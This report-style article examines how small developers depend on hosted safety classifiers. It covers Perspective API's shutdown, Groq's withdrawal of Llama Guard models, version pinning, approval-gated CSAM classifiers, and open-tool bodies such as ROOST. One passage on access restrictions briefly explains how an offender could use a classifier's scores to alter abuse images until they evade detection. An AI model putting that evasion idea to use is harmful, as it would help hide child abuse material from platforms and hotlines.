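Discourse, which makes forum software, offers a plugin that connects a forum to Perspective. An administrator can have the plugin ask people to reconsider a comment before they post it, or flag the comment for moderators afterwards. Discourse suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for the warning and above 0.9 for the flag. It says a friendly message with a swear word would cross the default threshold on the standard toxicity score but not on the "severe toxicity" score. Administrators who followed this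 advice chose settings that fit Perspective's scale and would not carry over to another company's classifier.

In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, eisammy (2026) wrote on 4 January 2026 that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community. They said Perspective was their only toxicity tool and that they would think about it later. Someone replied that Gemini Flash 2.0 was several versions old and recommended the current one. Eight days after eisammy's post, AquaL1te (2026) told other users about Perspective's closure and asked whether Discourse had a plan they could follow.

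Discourse suggested using its AI plugin, which sends posts to a general language model with instructions written for that community. According to a summary of the thread, Discourse staff also recommended newer "decision models" as a cheaper and more flexible option. This advice is reasonable, but following it takes more work for a volunteer moderator than using Perspective did, because someone has to write the instructions, choose a model and test the two together. A forum that chooses Gemini also remains dependent on Google.

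None of these operators reports having finished migrating. A handful of posts cannot show how many forums have finished, because people who switched without trouble had little reason to write about it.

Other companies now advertise replacements for Perspective. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* matches seven of Perspective's scores to its own categories and describes six as "Covered by OpenAI provider". A forum that moved to Vettly would depend on two companies instead of one. Vettly also maps ordinary toxicity, severe toxicity and insults to a single harassment category, and recommends a lower threshold for severe toxicity. On a scale where higher means worse, a lower threshold flags more posts. An administrator who had chosen the severe toxicity score to let friendly swearing through could end up flagging it.

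In *Perspective API shuts down December 31, 2026*, ExtraLenses offers software that a forum can run on its own server and promises that nobody will need to change their moderation code. This would save some work, but a new model would not return the same scores as Perspective just because it accepts requests in the same format, so the forum would still have to find new thresholds.

A forum could make it easier to replace Perspective by saving its scores for old posts before January 2027, when they will no longer be available. Suppose the forum sends 5,000 old posts to Perspective and 100 score above the forum's threshold of 0.9. It can run the replacement on the same posts, find the threshold that also flags 100, and have moderators read the posts on which the two classifiers disagree.

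Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores on a larger scale, for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Their archive holds the scores and text identifiers but not the texts. Researchers can use it as a fixed record for comparison, but it cannot score new comments. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and its instructions to the people who labelled the training data, and they propose ten requirements for a successor.

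Some of Jigsaw's work will survive in Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. A forum can download Detoxify and keep it. However, it covers only seven languages, and its makers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent, so it would flag a friendly message that contains a swear word.

### Groq's withdrawal of two Llama Guards

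Groq's *Model Deprecation* lists the models the host has withdrawn, with dates and recommended replacements. On 9 May 2025, Groq emailed users of Llama Guard 3 that the model would go offline on 6 June, 28 days later, and recommended Llama Guard 4. On 10 February 2026, Groq gave users of Llama Guard 4 until 5 March, or 23 days, and recommended OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

Groq treated guardrail users the same as users of its other models, for which notice ranged from a week or less to about three months. Groq promises a clear migration path for what it calls production models, but it may withdraw preview models at short notice and tells customers not to use them in live products. A small developer should check whether a guardrail is a production or preview model before relying on it.

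The first move, from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4, was technically simple. Both models give verdicts in the same form, so the bookkeeping company could have changed the model's name in its code and run its tests again. A company in Lyon had a harder problem, because Meta excludes European companies from its multimodal models. The exclusion does not cover Llama Guard 3, which reads only text, but it probably barred the company from using Llama Guard 4, the replacement Groq recommended.

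The second move required much more work, because the two models differ in almost every way that affects a developer's code.

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Text and images | Text only |
| Rules | Fourteen built-in categories | A policy the developer writes |
| Reply | "safe", or "unsafe" and category codes | Reasoning, then a verdict in the format the policy requests |
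| Parameters | 12 billion | 20 billion |

The company would first have to write a policy. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes all fourteen categories in about 350 words. The company could start from these descriptions, but it would need to reword them for users' messages because each one begins with "Responses that". It would also have to add its own definitions and borderline cases. Meta's whole description of sexual content, for example, is "Responses that contain erotica". That was enough for Llama Guard 4 because it had learned from training examples what Meta counts as erotica, but a model that never saw those examples would have only the policy's wording to go on.

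The code that reads the verdicts would also need rewriting. If the old code blocks a message only when the reply contains the word "unsafe", and the company's new policy asks for a 0 or a 1, every message will pass. Meta's sample code limits Llama Guard 4's reply to ten tokens, which is enough for a verdict and a category code. A developer who kept that limit would cut off gpt-oss-safeguard partway through its reasoning and get no verdict.

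The company would need a separate check for the photographs of receipts that shopkeepers send. It could use another guardrail, stop accepting images, or extract the text from each picture and check only that. It would lose only a weak filter, though. In Meta's tests on answers to questions about a single image, Llama Guard 4 caught 41 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of harmless answers.

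Then the company would have to test the new model on its own messages. This would take an afternoon if it already had a labelled test set, but otherwise somebody would need to spend about 104 hours reading messages, by the earlier estimate. The 23 days between Groq's email and the shutdown contained about 16 full working days, so one of the five employees would have spent nearly all of them on this. The company would also have had to write the policy, change the code and find an image check in the same 23 days.

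Groq started returning errors on 5 March, and the effect on a company that had missed the email would have depended on its code. If the code treated an error as a failed check and blocked the message, the chatbot would have stopped working and somebody would have noticed within minutes. If the code let messages through whenever the guardrail gave no verdict, the chatbot would have kept running without a filter. Perspective's users face the same two possibilities on 1 January 2027. They can prepare by disconnecting the classifier in a test system and seeing what the software does.

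Companies didn't have to follow Groq's recommendation. Llama Guard 4's weights were still available, and NVIDIA still listed the model in August 2026, though under trial terms. A company could have moved to another host or rented a graphics card, keeping its categories and most of its code. This would have required some money and a day or two of work, which may well be less than adapting to a different kind of guardrail would require.

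In June 2026, Groq announced the withdrawal of four general models, including Llama 4 Scout, from which Meta made Llama Guard 4. Small customers on free and developer accounts lost access, but Groq exempted enterprise customers whose contracts committed them to spend a certain amount. Groq included no such exemption in its notices about the two Llama Guards, so it is unclear from them whether larger customers kept those models for longer.

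### Meta after Llama

On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the release a clean break from Llama, though Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the Muse family would also include open models. *Life After Llama* (2026), an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported concern among developers who had built projects on Llama.

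Meta kept its newest models closed for only about four months. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026), Meta announced in August that it would focus on open weights again and released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the model's Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

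In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new licence with "limited commercial terms", under which many developers can use the model for free. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a change of direction. The change was partial, because Meta still keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

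Meta launched Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, together with LlamaFirewall, a tool for combining several safety checks, and a second version of Prompt Guard. It had published four generations of Llama Guard in under a year and a half. No fifth generation appears in its announcements or developer pages from the following eighteen months, though Meta could be preparing one it has not announced.

The material Meta published with its new open models supports the same conclusion. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* strongly recommends that developers deploy the model with "additional guardrails", such as having a person confirm irreversible actions, but it names no guardrail model. The released files it lists are the model, compressed copies, an image encoder and a small model that speeds up generation. They include no safety classifier. Meta writes that it tested Muse Glimmer with safeguards that filter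 prompts and answers, so it evidently had such filters, but the document does not identify them. The Muse Spark Open announcement mentions extra safety training inside the main model but no separate guardrail.

Meta still presents the old tools as current. In August 2026, its documentation for Prompt Guard 2 still called the model "new", sixteen months after release. In September, the safety menu on Meta's developer site listed "Llama Protections" alongside the Muse models. On the protections page, Meta describes itself as a pioneer of an open approach to AI. It does not promise a new version of any tool there or give a date for one.

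It is less clear whether the hosted version is still available. At launch, Meta offered Llama Guard 4 through its Llama API as a limited preview. The menu on the September site lists an API for the Muse models but not the Llama API, though the service may still be running.

### What users keep

Unlike a service, which can stop for everyone on a single day, a downloaded model keeps working until its user deletes it or can no longer run it.

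| Event | Notice | What ended | What users still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw closes Perspective | At least 11 months | All access to the model | Scores they saved |
| Groq withdraws Llama Guard 3 | 28 days | One host's service | Downloadable weights |
| Groq withdraws Llama Guard 4 | 23 days | One host's service | Downloadable weights and other hosts |
| Meta releases no new Llama Guard | None | Apparently, improvements | Working weights that are getting older |

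Perspective's users got by far the longest notice, but they could never download the model, so they can keep only a record of its past scores. Groq's customers had less than a month's notice but could move to another host running the same model. Open weights therefore help even a company that has never downloaded any, because other hosts can offer the same model. They help less when a developer has no machine to run the model on and nobody to maintain one, because it then depends on another host choosing to offer the model.

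Meta's users have lost nothing yet. Their licence continues unless they break its terms, and the bookkeeping company could run Llama Guard 4 in 2030 if it still had suitable software. But the model will gradually become outdated. Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims can require current facts, and a model released in April 2025 contains no information about a change to voting rules made in 2026. People will also invent new frauds and new ways to disguise them. The company can add fixed rules or train the model further, if it has the skill.

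Meta instructs developers using Llama Guard 4 to install a special preview version of Transformers, a widely used library for running models. If later versions stopped supporting the model, a company that had saved only the weights might struggle to use it. The company should also keep copies of the library and every other program the model needs.

It should also make that copy while the download still works. In its FAQ, Meta answers a question about why Llama 3.1 70B is no longer available through the download process by telling people to use Llama 3.3 instead. People who already had the older model could keep using it.

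### Version pinning and the "latest" alias

Version pinning means fixing the exact version of a model in use, so that its behaviour cannot change unannounced. A company that keeps its own copy of the weights has already done this. A company whose software downloads the model at each start needs to specify the exact revision, because a publisher can replace the files without changing the model's name.

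Changes to a classifier are harder to detect when it is a hosted service. Developers can call OpenAI's moderation service under the name "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that OpenAI can assign to a different model at any time. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this repeats Perspective's arrangement, in which a free service has fixed categories and a model that can change while its name stays the same. They do not report an unannounced change by OpenAI, but the concern is that a developer using the alias would have no reliable way to know about one.

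Suppose the bookkeeping company shows a helpline number whenever a message scores above 0.5 for self-harm, and a shopkeeper's desperate message scores 0.55. OpenAI then points the alias to a new model that is more accurate overall but gives slightly lower scores. The same message now scores 0.45, and the shopkeeper doesn't see the helpline number. The company's code hasn't changed and the service returns no error, so the only sign is a small drop in the number of flags.

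If OpenAI offers a dated version, the company should call that one and move to a newer version only after testing it. Even an exact name does not guarantee that the same model will answer. In December 2024, Groq began answering requests for Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B. It did this for five weeks, then started returning errors instead. Groq had announced the switch two weeks before it began and warned that responses might differ. For some withdrawals, Groq may still switch customers automatically to the recommended replacement. If a host did this with a guardrail, the developer's old code might misread every verdict.

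Pinning also leaves a model's mistakes uncorrected. If OpenAI fixed a weakness in how its model recognises threats, a company on the older version would keep missing those threats until it switched. A small developer therefore needs to set aside time to test new versions, perhaps twice a year.

When a model takes a policy in the prompt, developers need to pin the policy as well as the model. Changing one sentence of the policy can alter verdicts as much as changing the model can, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. The bookkeeping company could store each policy with a date and record which policy, model and threshold produced each verdict. If complaints rose, it could then check what had changed beforehand.

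A developer who cannot pin a service to one version can still monitor it for changes. Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts that they rescore whenever they add a model. The bookkeeping company could send the same 200 messages to OpenAI's free service every night and compare the scores with those from the first night. If many scores shifted at once, the model would probably have changed, and the company could run its full test the next morning. The 200 should include plenty of messages that score close to the threshold, because those would cross it first.

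## Classifiers for child sexual abuse material, available only on approval

The bookkeeping company can keep a control set of messages to test a hosted guardrail, but in most countries it could not lawfully keep a control set of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The ban on possessing these images prevents almost all developers from training a classifier to detect them or measuring how many someone else's classifier misses.

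Even large AI companies use classifiers made by others to detect child sexual abuse material. OpenAI has checked uploads to its products with a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. In November 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier, which other organisations can use for free if OpenAI approves them.

### Known images and new ones

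The older way to find CSAM is hash matching. Software converts each upload into a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that still matches after somebody resizes or compresses the picture. It then compares the hash with a list of fingerprints of images that people have already verified as CSAM. The developer never needs the verified images themselves.

A developer needs both the matching software and a list, and OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* warns that some services provide only one. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, offers eligible companies sublicences to Microsoft's PhotoDNA software through a free programme. Meta has matching software called PDQ. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline, supplies lists. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, offers eligible small businesses and start-ups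 a matching service that takes little technical skill to set up.

Hash matching finds only pictures that someone has already verified as abuse material. People who blackmail children over sexual images or misuse image generators keep producing new material. Classifiers can catch some of it because they estimate from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse.

A developer who has both a hash-matching tool and a classifier should run the hash check first. OpenAI forbids developers from sending known CSAM to its moderation models, so only images without a match should go on to the classifier.

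### OpenAI's classifier and the conditions of approval

The classifier that OpenAI released on 16 November 2026 gives one signal for suspected CSAM and another for whether that material may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI calls it the first broadly available classifier to include the second signal. That signal can help staff decide which images to review first, though an AI-generated image may still depict a real child.

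Approved developers call the classifier through OpenAI's moderation service as "omni-moderation-csam-latest" and send each image in a separate request. The ordinary moderation model can't replace it, because that model's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. OpenAI warns that the ordinary model returns a score of 0 for text-only categories when it receives an image alone. A careless developer could take that 0 to mean the image is safe. OpenAI also tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to the ordinary model.

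According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC to get approval, and other free tools for finding new CSAM have the same condition. ROOST is a non-profit that makes free safety software, including Coop, a review tool that OpenAI connected to the classifier at launch.

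The condition is hard for a small company to meet without such a tool. Suppose five people run a photo-editing app and install Coop on their own server. Coop puts any upload that the classifier scores above their chosen threshold into a review queue. A trained reviewer decides whether the upload is CSAM, Coop records the decision, and the reviewer can report CSAM to NCMEC from the same program. The team can also set rules that act on some scores automatically, and users can appeal. According to ROOST, Coop is the only free tool that provides both review and reporting, so the team would pay nothing for software.

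However, Coop does not provide a reviewer, so one of the five would have to look at suspected abuse images. OpenAI's guide recommends training, support and a well-being programme for anyone who does this. The team would also need a plan for urgent cases and someone to answer police requests.

US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, but not to search for it. A company that starts using a classifier will therefore probably take on legal duties it could have avoided by not looking. This gives companies a reason not to scan, even when the software is free.

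### The other suppliers

| Supplier | Checks | Access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images | Free to approved organisations |
| Thorn (Safer) | Images, video and text | Commercial product |
| Hive | Images and video | Through a project that a Hive representative sets up |
| Google (Content Safety API) | Images and video | Free to approved organisations |
| BudgetPixel | Images, video and text prompts | Payment per call |

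Some rows in the table share a source. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documentation describes its classifier as a partnership with Thorn. Thorn sells fingerprint matching and a classifier, and an AI company can use either one on training data, user inputs and model outputs. Google's tool gives each image or video a priority for review, which is higher when the content is more likely to be CSAM.

BudgetPixel, a much smaller vendor, charges 2 credits per call plus 3 per image and 15 per video. It keeps any media that its classifier flags, passes it to human reviewers and reports what they confirm. This could suit a team without its own reviewers. But BudgetPixel samples only five frames from a video of up to five minutes, so it could easily miss a short scene of abuse.

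ROOST says classifiers for new material have often been "prohibitively expensive". OpenAI's release matters to small developers largely because it is free and because Coop makes the remaining conditions easier to meet.

### How OpenAI tested the classifier

The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier covers offline and online tests. In offline tests, the model judges a fixed set of images whose correct labels are known and which OpenAI held back from training. Online tests use images that people have uploaded, which is closer to daily use, but not every image has a label.

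From the online test, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to contain abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

Both describe the same improvement. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 showed abuse, 20 per cent of its flags were correct. The new classifier would flag 520 images, including about the same 200 cases, so about 38 per cent of its flags would be correct.

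OpenAI's comparison also implies that at most 52 per cent of the images the old tool flagged were abusive, so roughly half or more of its flags were wrong. The comparison doesn't show the new classifier's precision, which could be 2 per cent, up from the old tool's 1, or nearly 80 per cent, up from 40. It also doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

The uploads came from ChatGPT, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), and another service's users may send very different pictures. Trials at three other companies give some idea of how the classifier performs elsewhere:

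| Company | Result | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Share of flags that led to action |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one kind of material |

fal's 72 per cent and invideo AI's 25 per cent do not show that the classifier worked three times as well at fal. fal counted only high-confidence flags, and a company may decide against a ban even when a flag was reasonable. SafetyKit's 90 per cent would need a false positive rate beside it before a developer could judge what that recall costs in wasted reviews.

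The most troubling results concern race. The main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups in the card. A developer could lower the threshold to catch more of these images, but reviewers would then have to look at more harmless images across all racial groups.

The cause of the gap is unclear from the percentages alone. The tags are estimates of race, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. The training images came from third parties, so OpenAI may not be able to correct the problem without new data from them. But if the test images resemble real cases, a platform that relies on this classifier will leave Black children less protected.

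OpenAI also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and says it has not tested the classifier on video. For developers whose users upload video, running the classifier on individual frames may not work as well as running it on photographs.

### Precision on different platforms

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common abuse images are among a platform's uploads, as it does with text. Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 85 per cent of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. Almost every flag is right if half the images in a test set show abuse, but only 46 per cent are right on an image generator where one upload in 1,000 does.

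The bookkeeping company might receive 10,000 photographs of receipts a month, and perhaps one upload in a million would be an abuse image. Its classifier would raise about ten false alarms a month, while a real case would occur about once in eight years. An employee would have to open each flagged picture, knowing it might show a child being abused, and a mistaken report could lead the police to investigate an innocent shopkeeper. Unless the company has reason to expect abuse, it would do better to accept only documents or to start with hash matching.

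Suppliers have tended not to share the error rates needed for such a calculation. When Thorn and Hive launched their classifier in 2024, Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, would not give figures to reporters. He said platforms would have no interest in a tool whose flags were wrong 99 times in 100, according to Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024). But even a good classifier's flags can be wrong that often on a platform where abuse is rare. At the invented rates above, this would happen if about one upload in 84,000 showed abuse.

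### The value of the model card

Rodriguez, Matias, François, Mitchell and Shen call OpenAI's model card a rare move in a field with very little transparency. They argue that it gives organisations what they need to set thresholds and plan for human review, and gives researchers a measure of progress. Companies have disclosed little partly because they fear criticism or legal liability. OpenAI accepted that risk and disclosed a gap in its classifier's detection between racial groups. Other suppliers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better or worse.

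At least one of the five is not a neutral observer, since François is at ROOST, which built Coop and worked with OpenAI on the launch. She, Matias and Mitchell had called for cards of this kind earlier in 2026, in an article with ROOST's Vinay Rao and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face. They had good reason to welcome the card, but the five's article draws attention to the card's worst result and says OpenAI should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement.

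A developer has no reason to think that a supplier that reports nothing is safer than one that reports a serious weakness. Coop puts some pressure on suppliers to publish by including a space for a model card with every outside tool it connects to, so a supplier that publishes nothing leaves visible blanks.

Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's figures, because researchers cannot gather CSAM to repeat the tests and organisations without approval cannot run the classifier even on harmless pictures. Approved users can calculate precision on their own platform from the share of flags that their reviewers confirm, but not recall, because they do not review the images that the classifier passes.

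A trusted body with lawful access to the images could compare all the suppliers' classifiers on one test set. OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent benchmarking, and ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of these tools. Portnoff was Thorn's vice president of data science in 2024, so she knows the subject well but has worked for one of the suppliers whose accuracy is in question.

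### Whether approval is justified

The best argument for restricting access is that an offender could use the classifier to avoid detection. Someone who could see its scores could keep altering an image until it passed, then upload it to any platform that used the same model. Downloadable weights would make this even easier, because no company would see the attempts. By approving users and hosting the classifier itself, OpenAI can know who is using it and cut off anyone who behaves suspiciously.

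Requiring review and reporting also guards against well-meaning misuse. A classifier's score cannot establish that an image is illegal, and a company without reviewers might ban innocent users based on a score alone. It might also delete real abuse images without reporting them, which would leave the child unidentified.

These reasons are much stronger than any for vetting people who want Llama Guard 4. Anyone can get other text guardrails, so Meta's form keeps few offenders from getting a useful tool.

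Restricting access also lets some abuse go unnoticed. ROOST writes that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. It warns that stricter laws without better tools could leave only established companies able to comply. A small team that fails the approval process may go without a classifier, and offenders can move to its platform.

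Developers outside the United States have an additional difficulty. OpenAI's guide tells developers to register with NCMEC "or your local reporting hotline", but the approval condition, as ROOST describes it, mentions only NCMEC. Coop's built-in reporting also covers only NCMEC. A photo-editing company in Lyon would need to find out whether a link to a French hotline is enough for approval. It may also need legal advice before it sends a suspected image to an American company's servers. OpenAI could help by accepting established national hotlines, and ROOST could help by adding them to Coop.

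Approved developers also depend on OpenAI much as forums depended on Jigsaw. They have no copy of the weights and no guarantee that the model behind the "latest" alias will stay the same. They might detect a change by testing the model on a control set of harmless pictures, but this could not show whether the new model misses more abuse. OpenAI could compensate by publishing new test results, broken down by race and age, before each change.

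Applications opened in November 2026, so there is little evidence yet about whom OpenAI rejects or how long decisions take. Restricting access to the classifier seems right, but keeping the approval process secret would not make the classifier harder to evade. OpenAI could publish its criteria, typical waiting times and a way to appeal without helping offenders.

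## Shared tools and institutions meant to reduce dependence

In 2018, Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned uploads for abuse and spam for companies such as GoFundMe and Indiegogo. Twitter cut those customers off 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). One of them, the chat platform Discord, had to build its own safety software. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, knew that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same tools privately, and he wondered why the industry could not share a common set.

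Discord later helped found ROOST, the non-profit that makes the review tool Coop. ROOST and the newer Open Secure AI Alliance both promote free safety tools that companies can run themselves. It is too early to tell whether these efforts have made small developers less dependent on large providers.

### ROOST

ROOST launched at an AI summit in Paris on 10 February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, an average of a little under $7 million a year. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) lists nine founding partners: four technology companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox), former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Knight Foundation, the AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute. ROOST did not break the total funding down by donor. Platformer noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap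 were not among the partners.

ROOST makes tools and lets the people who use them set the content rules. Its first two tools were Osprey, which Discord donated, and Coop, which ROOST acquired from a company called Cove. Osprey applies an operator's rules to activity on a platform and helps staff investigate abuse. For example, a forum could use it to hold back posts from any account that sends the same message fifty times in an hour. Because the forum runs the software itself, nobody else could shut it off the way Twitter shut off Smyte.

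Some organisations do use Osprey. In ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*, Jim Mackenzie of the Matrix.org Foundation, which supports an open messaging network, calls it "an important puzzle piece" in protecting users. ROOST has also published an account of how the social network Bluesky uses it. But the Matrix.org Foundation and Bluesky both have people who work on safety, so their experience doesn't show that a company of five people could run Osprey.

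ROOST is also small. Its roadmap covers only what its current team can build, and other requests go on a wishlist. Its president, Camille François, acknowledged in *ROOST in Review* (2025) that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable.

ROOST's main contribution to guardrail models is its work with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's announcement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, describes "months of joint technical work" before the release. Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, said the model was "skillful at understanding different policies" in ROOST's tests, but the announcement gives no error rates.

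ROOST launched its Model Community, a group for people who use open models in safety work, at the same time as gpt-oss-safeguard, so the community as a group had no part in testing the model before release. Its first event was a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face in San Francisco on 8 December 2025, where developers could try the public version. The community may be most useful as a source of help. OpenAI doesn't support developers who run gpt-oss-safeguard, so the bookkeeping company's best chance of getting advice on a badly worded policy is probably to ask someone who has already written a similar one.

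### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for securing AI systems, particularly agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. It started with more than 35 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cloudflare and Hugging Face, and had more than 120 by 4 August.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the alliance. Meta is also missing from the longer member list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. This is a little surprising, because Meta had just signed an open letter with NVIDIA and Microsoft supporting open-weight models, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

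Of the eight main publishers of guardrail models, only IBM, Mistral AI and NVIDIA are on the list. The publishers of Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard are not. OpenAI and Google, though absent from the list, have supported shared work on security as founding sponsors of an older body, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), alongside Anthropic and NVIDIA.

The Alliance has done little for guardrail models so far. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes what members had contributed by early August. The two items closest to a small developer's needs are NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails framework and Mistral AI's Shieldstral, which came out that day. Both would have been available to download without the Alliance, since NeMo Guardrails predates it and Mistral AI trained Shieldstral itself.

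Most of the other contributions check an agent's identity, limit what it can access, or search code for weaknesses. They would matter if the bookkeeping company's chatbot could make payments, but they are of little use for a chatbot that only answers questions about vans.

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) could eventually help with guardrails. It would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn the people affected and publish recommendations. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), organisations could preserve evidence such as prompts and the versions of the models and safeguards involved. If twenty companies reported that the same invoice fraud had got past the same guardrail, the guardrail's publisher could learn of a weakness that each company might have dismissed as bad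 luck. However, SAFE is a draft about security incidents, and it is unclear whether a guardrail's ordinary failure to flag a message would count as one.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, took over the Alliance on 2 September 2026 and promised "neutral governance". The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined. Virtualization & Cloud Review's account of the announcement mentioned no charter, board or voting rules. The Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had an enrolment form and a link to the SAFE draft but no governing documents. A charter may well exist, since Linux Foundation projects usually have one. CoSAI has a governing board and a technical steering committee.

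### One interface for many guardrails

A developer who switches guardrails needs code that works with the new one, even if the new one is free. Mozilla.ai's open-source library any-guardrail reduces that work by putting many guardrails behind one programming interface. The developer calls the same function, "validate", for every model, and the library returns the result in standard fields. The most important field, "valid", is true if the content passes and false if it doesn't.

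If the bookkeeping company had been using the library when Groq withdrew Llama Guard 4, nobody would have had to rewrite the code that looked for the word "unsafe", because the company's code would have blocked a message whenever "valid" was false. It would also have blocked the message if the model's reply was garbled, because the library counts a garbled reply as a failed check.

The fields are the same for every model, but their contents differ. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the library leaves the "score" field empty for that model because the model returns a verdict without a probability. The library does fill in the field for Qwen3Guard. If the company's code blocked everything scoring above 0.7, it would have no number to compare after a switch from Qwen3Guard to gpt-oss-safeguard. Even if both models returned scores, the company would need a new threshold, as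 forums leaving Perspective do.

Categories cause a similar problem, because the library reports every violation that gpt-oss-safeguard finds under one name, "policy_violation". A rule that sends messages about suicide to an employee and refuses messages about fraud would stop working after the switch. The company could restore the rule by running the model twice, with a separate policy for each subject, but that would double the number of calls.

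For this model, the library also accepts only one piece of text at a time, with no separate field for the chatbot's answer. To check an answer, a developer has to paste the question and answer together and explain in the policy which is which.

### Ten requirements for a successor to Perspective

Free tools and a common interface make it easier to leave a provider, but they don't guarantee that the replacement will be more dependable. Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for whatever replaces the Perspective API, five technical and five about governance. They had researchers in mind, but they think seven apply to any measuring tool.

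The next table applies all ten to three guardrails that a small developer might use. The first five rows are the technical requirements.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed version that others can cite, with a record of each test | Partly: fixed weights, but users must version their prompts | Partly: fixed weights, but users must version their policies | No: the model behind the "latest" name can change |
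| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Partly: described categories and a model card | Partly: the developer's policy defines harm | No |
| Context | Information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Partly: reads the conversation | Partly: the developer can add it to the text | Not rated |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | No: verdict only | No: verdict and reasoning | No: the model's own confidence |
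| Languages | Separate test results for every supported language | Partly: an average for seven languages | Partly: 14 languages, but on exam questions | Not rated |
| Independence | Open source, with no single vendor in control | No: Meta's model and licence | Partly: OpenAI's model, Apache 2.0 licence | No |
| Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling rules open to audit | Weights only | Weights only | No |
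| Legitimacy | Definitions written with the people affected, with disagreements kept | Partly: categories from a consortium | Left to the developer | No: OpenAI's categories |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits and published repairs | No such programme announced | No such programme announced | No such programme announced |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that one can leave | No: Meta alone, though copies survive | No: OpenAI alone, though copies survive | No: OpenAI alone |

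Hartmann and colleagues themselves criticize the reproducibility and validity of OpenAI's service. They credit Llama Guard with an improvement on context but also criticize its reproducibility, because people seldom record which version of a prompt they used. The other entries come from applying the researchers' definitions to what Meta and OpenAI have published.

They are slightly generous in crediting Llama Guard with using context. They do so because the developer can define harm in the prompt, but that is different from information about who is speaking to whom. Llama Guard does read earlier messages, though, whereas Perspective scored each text in isolation.

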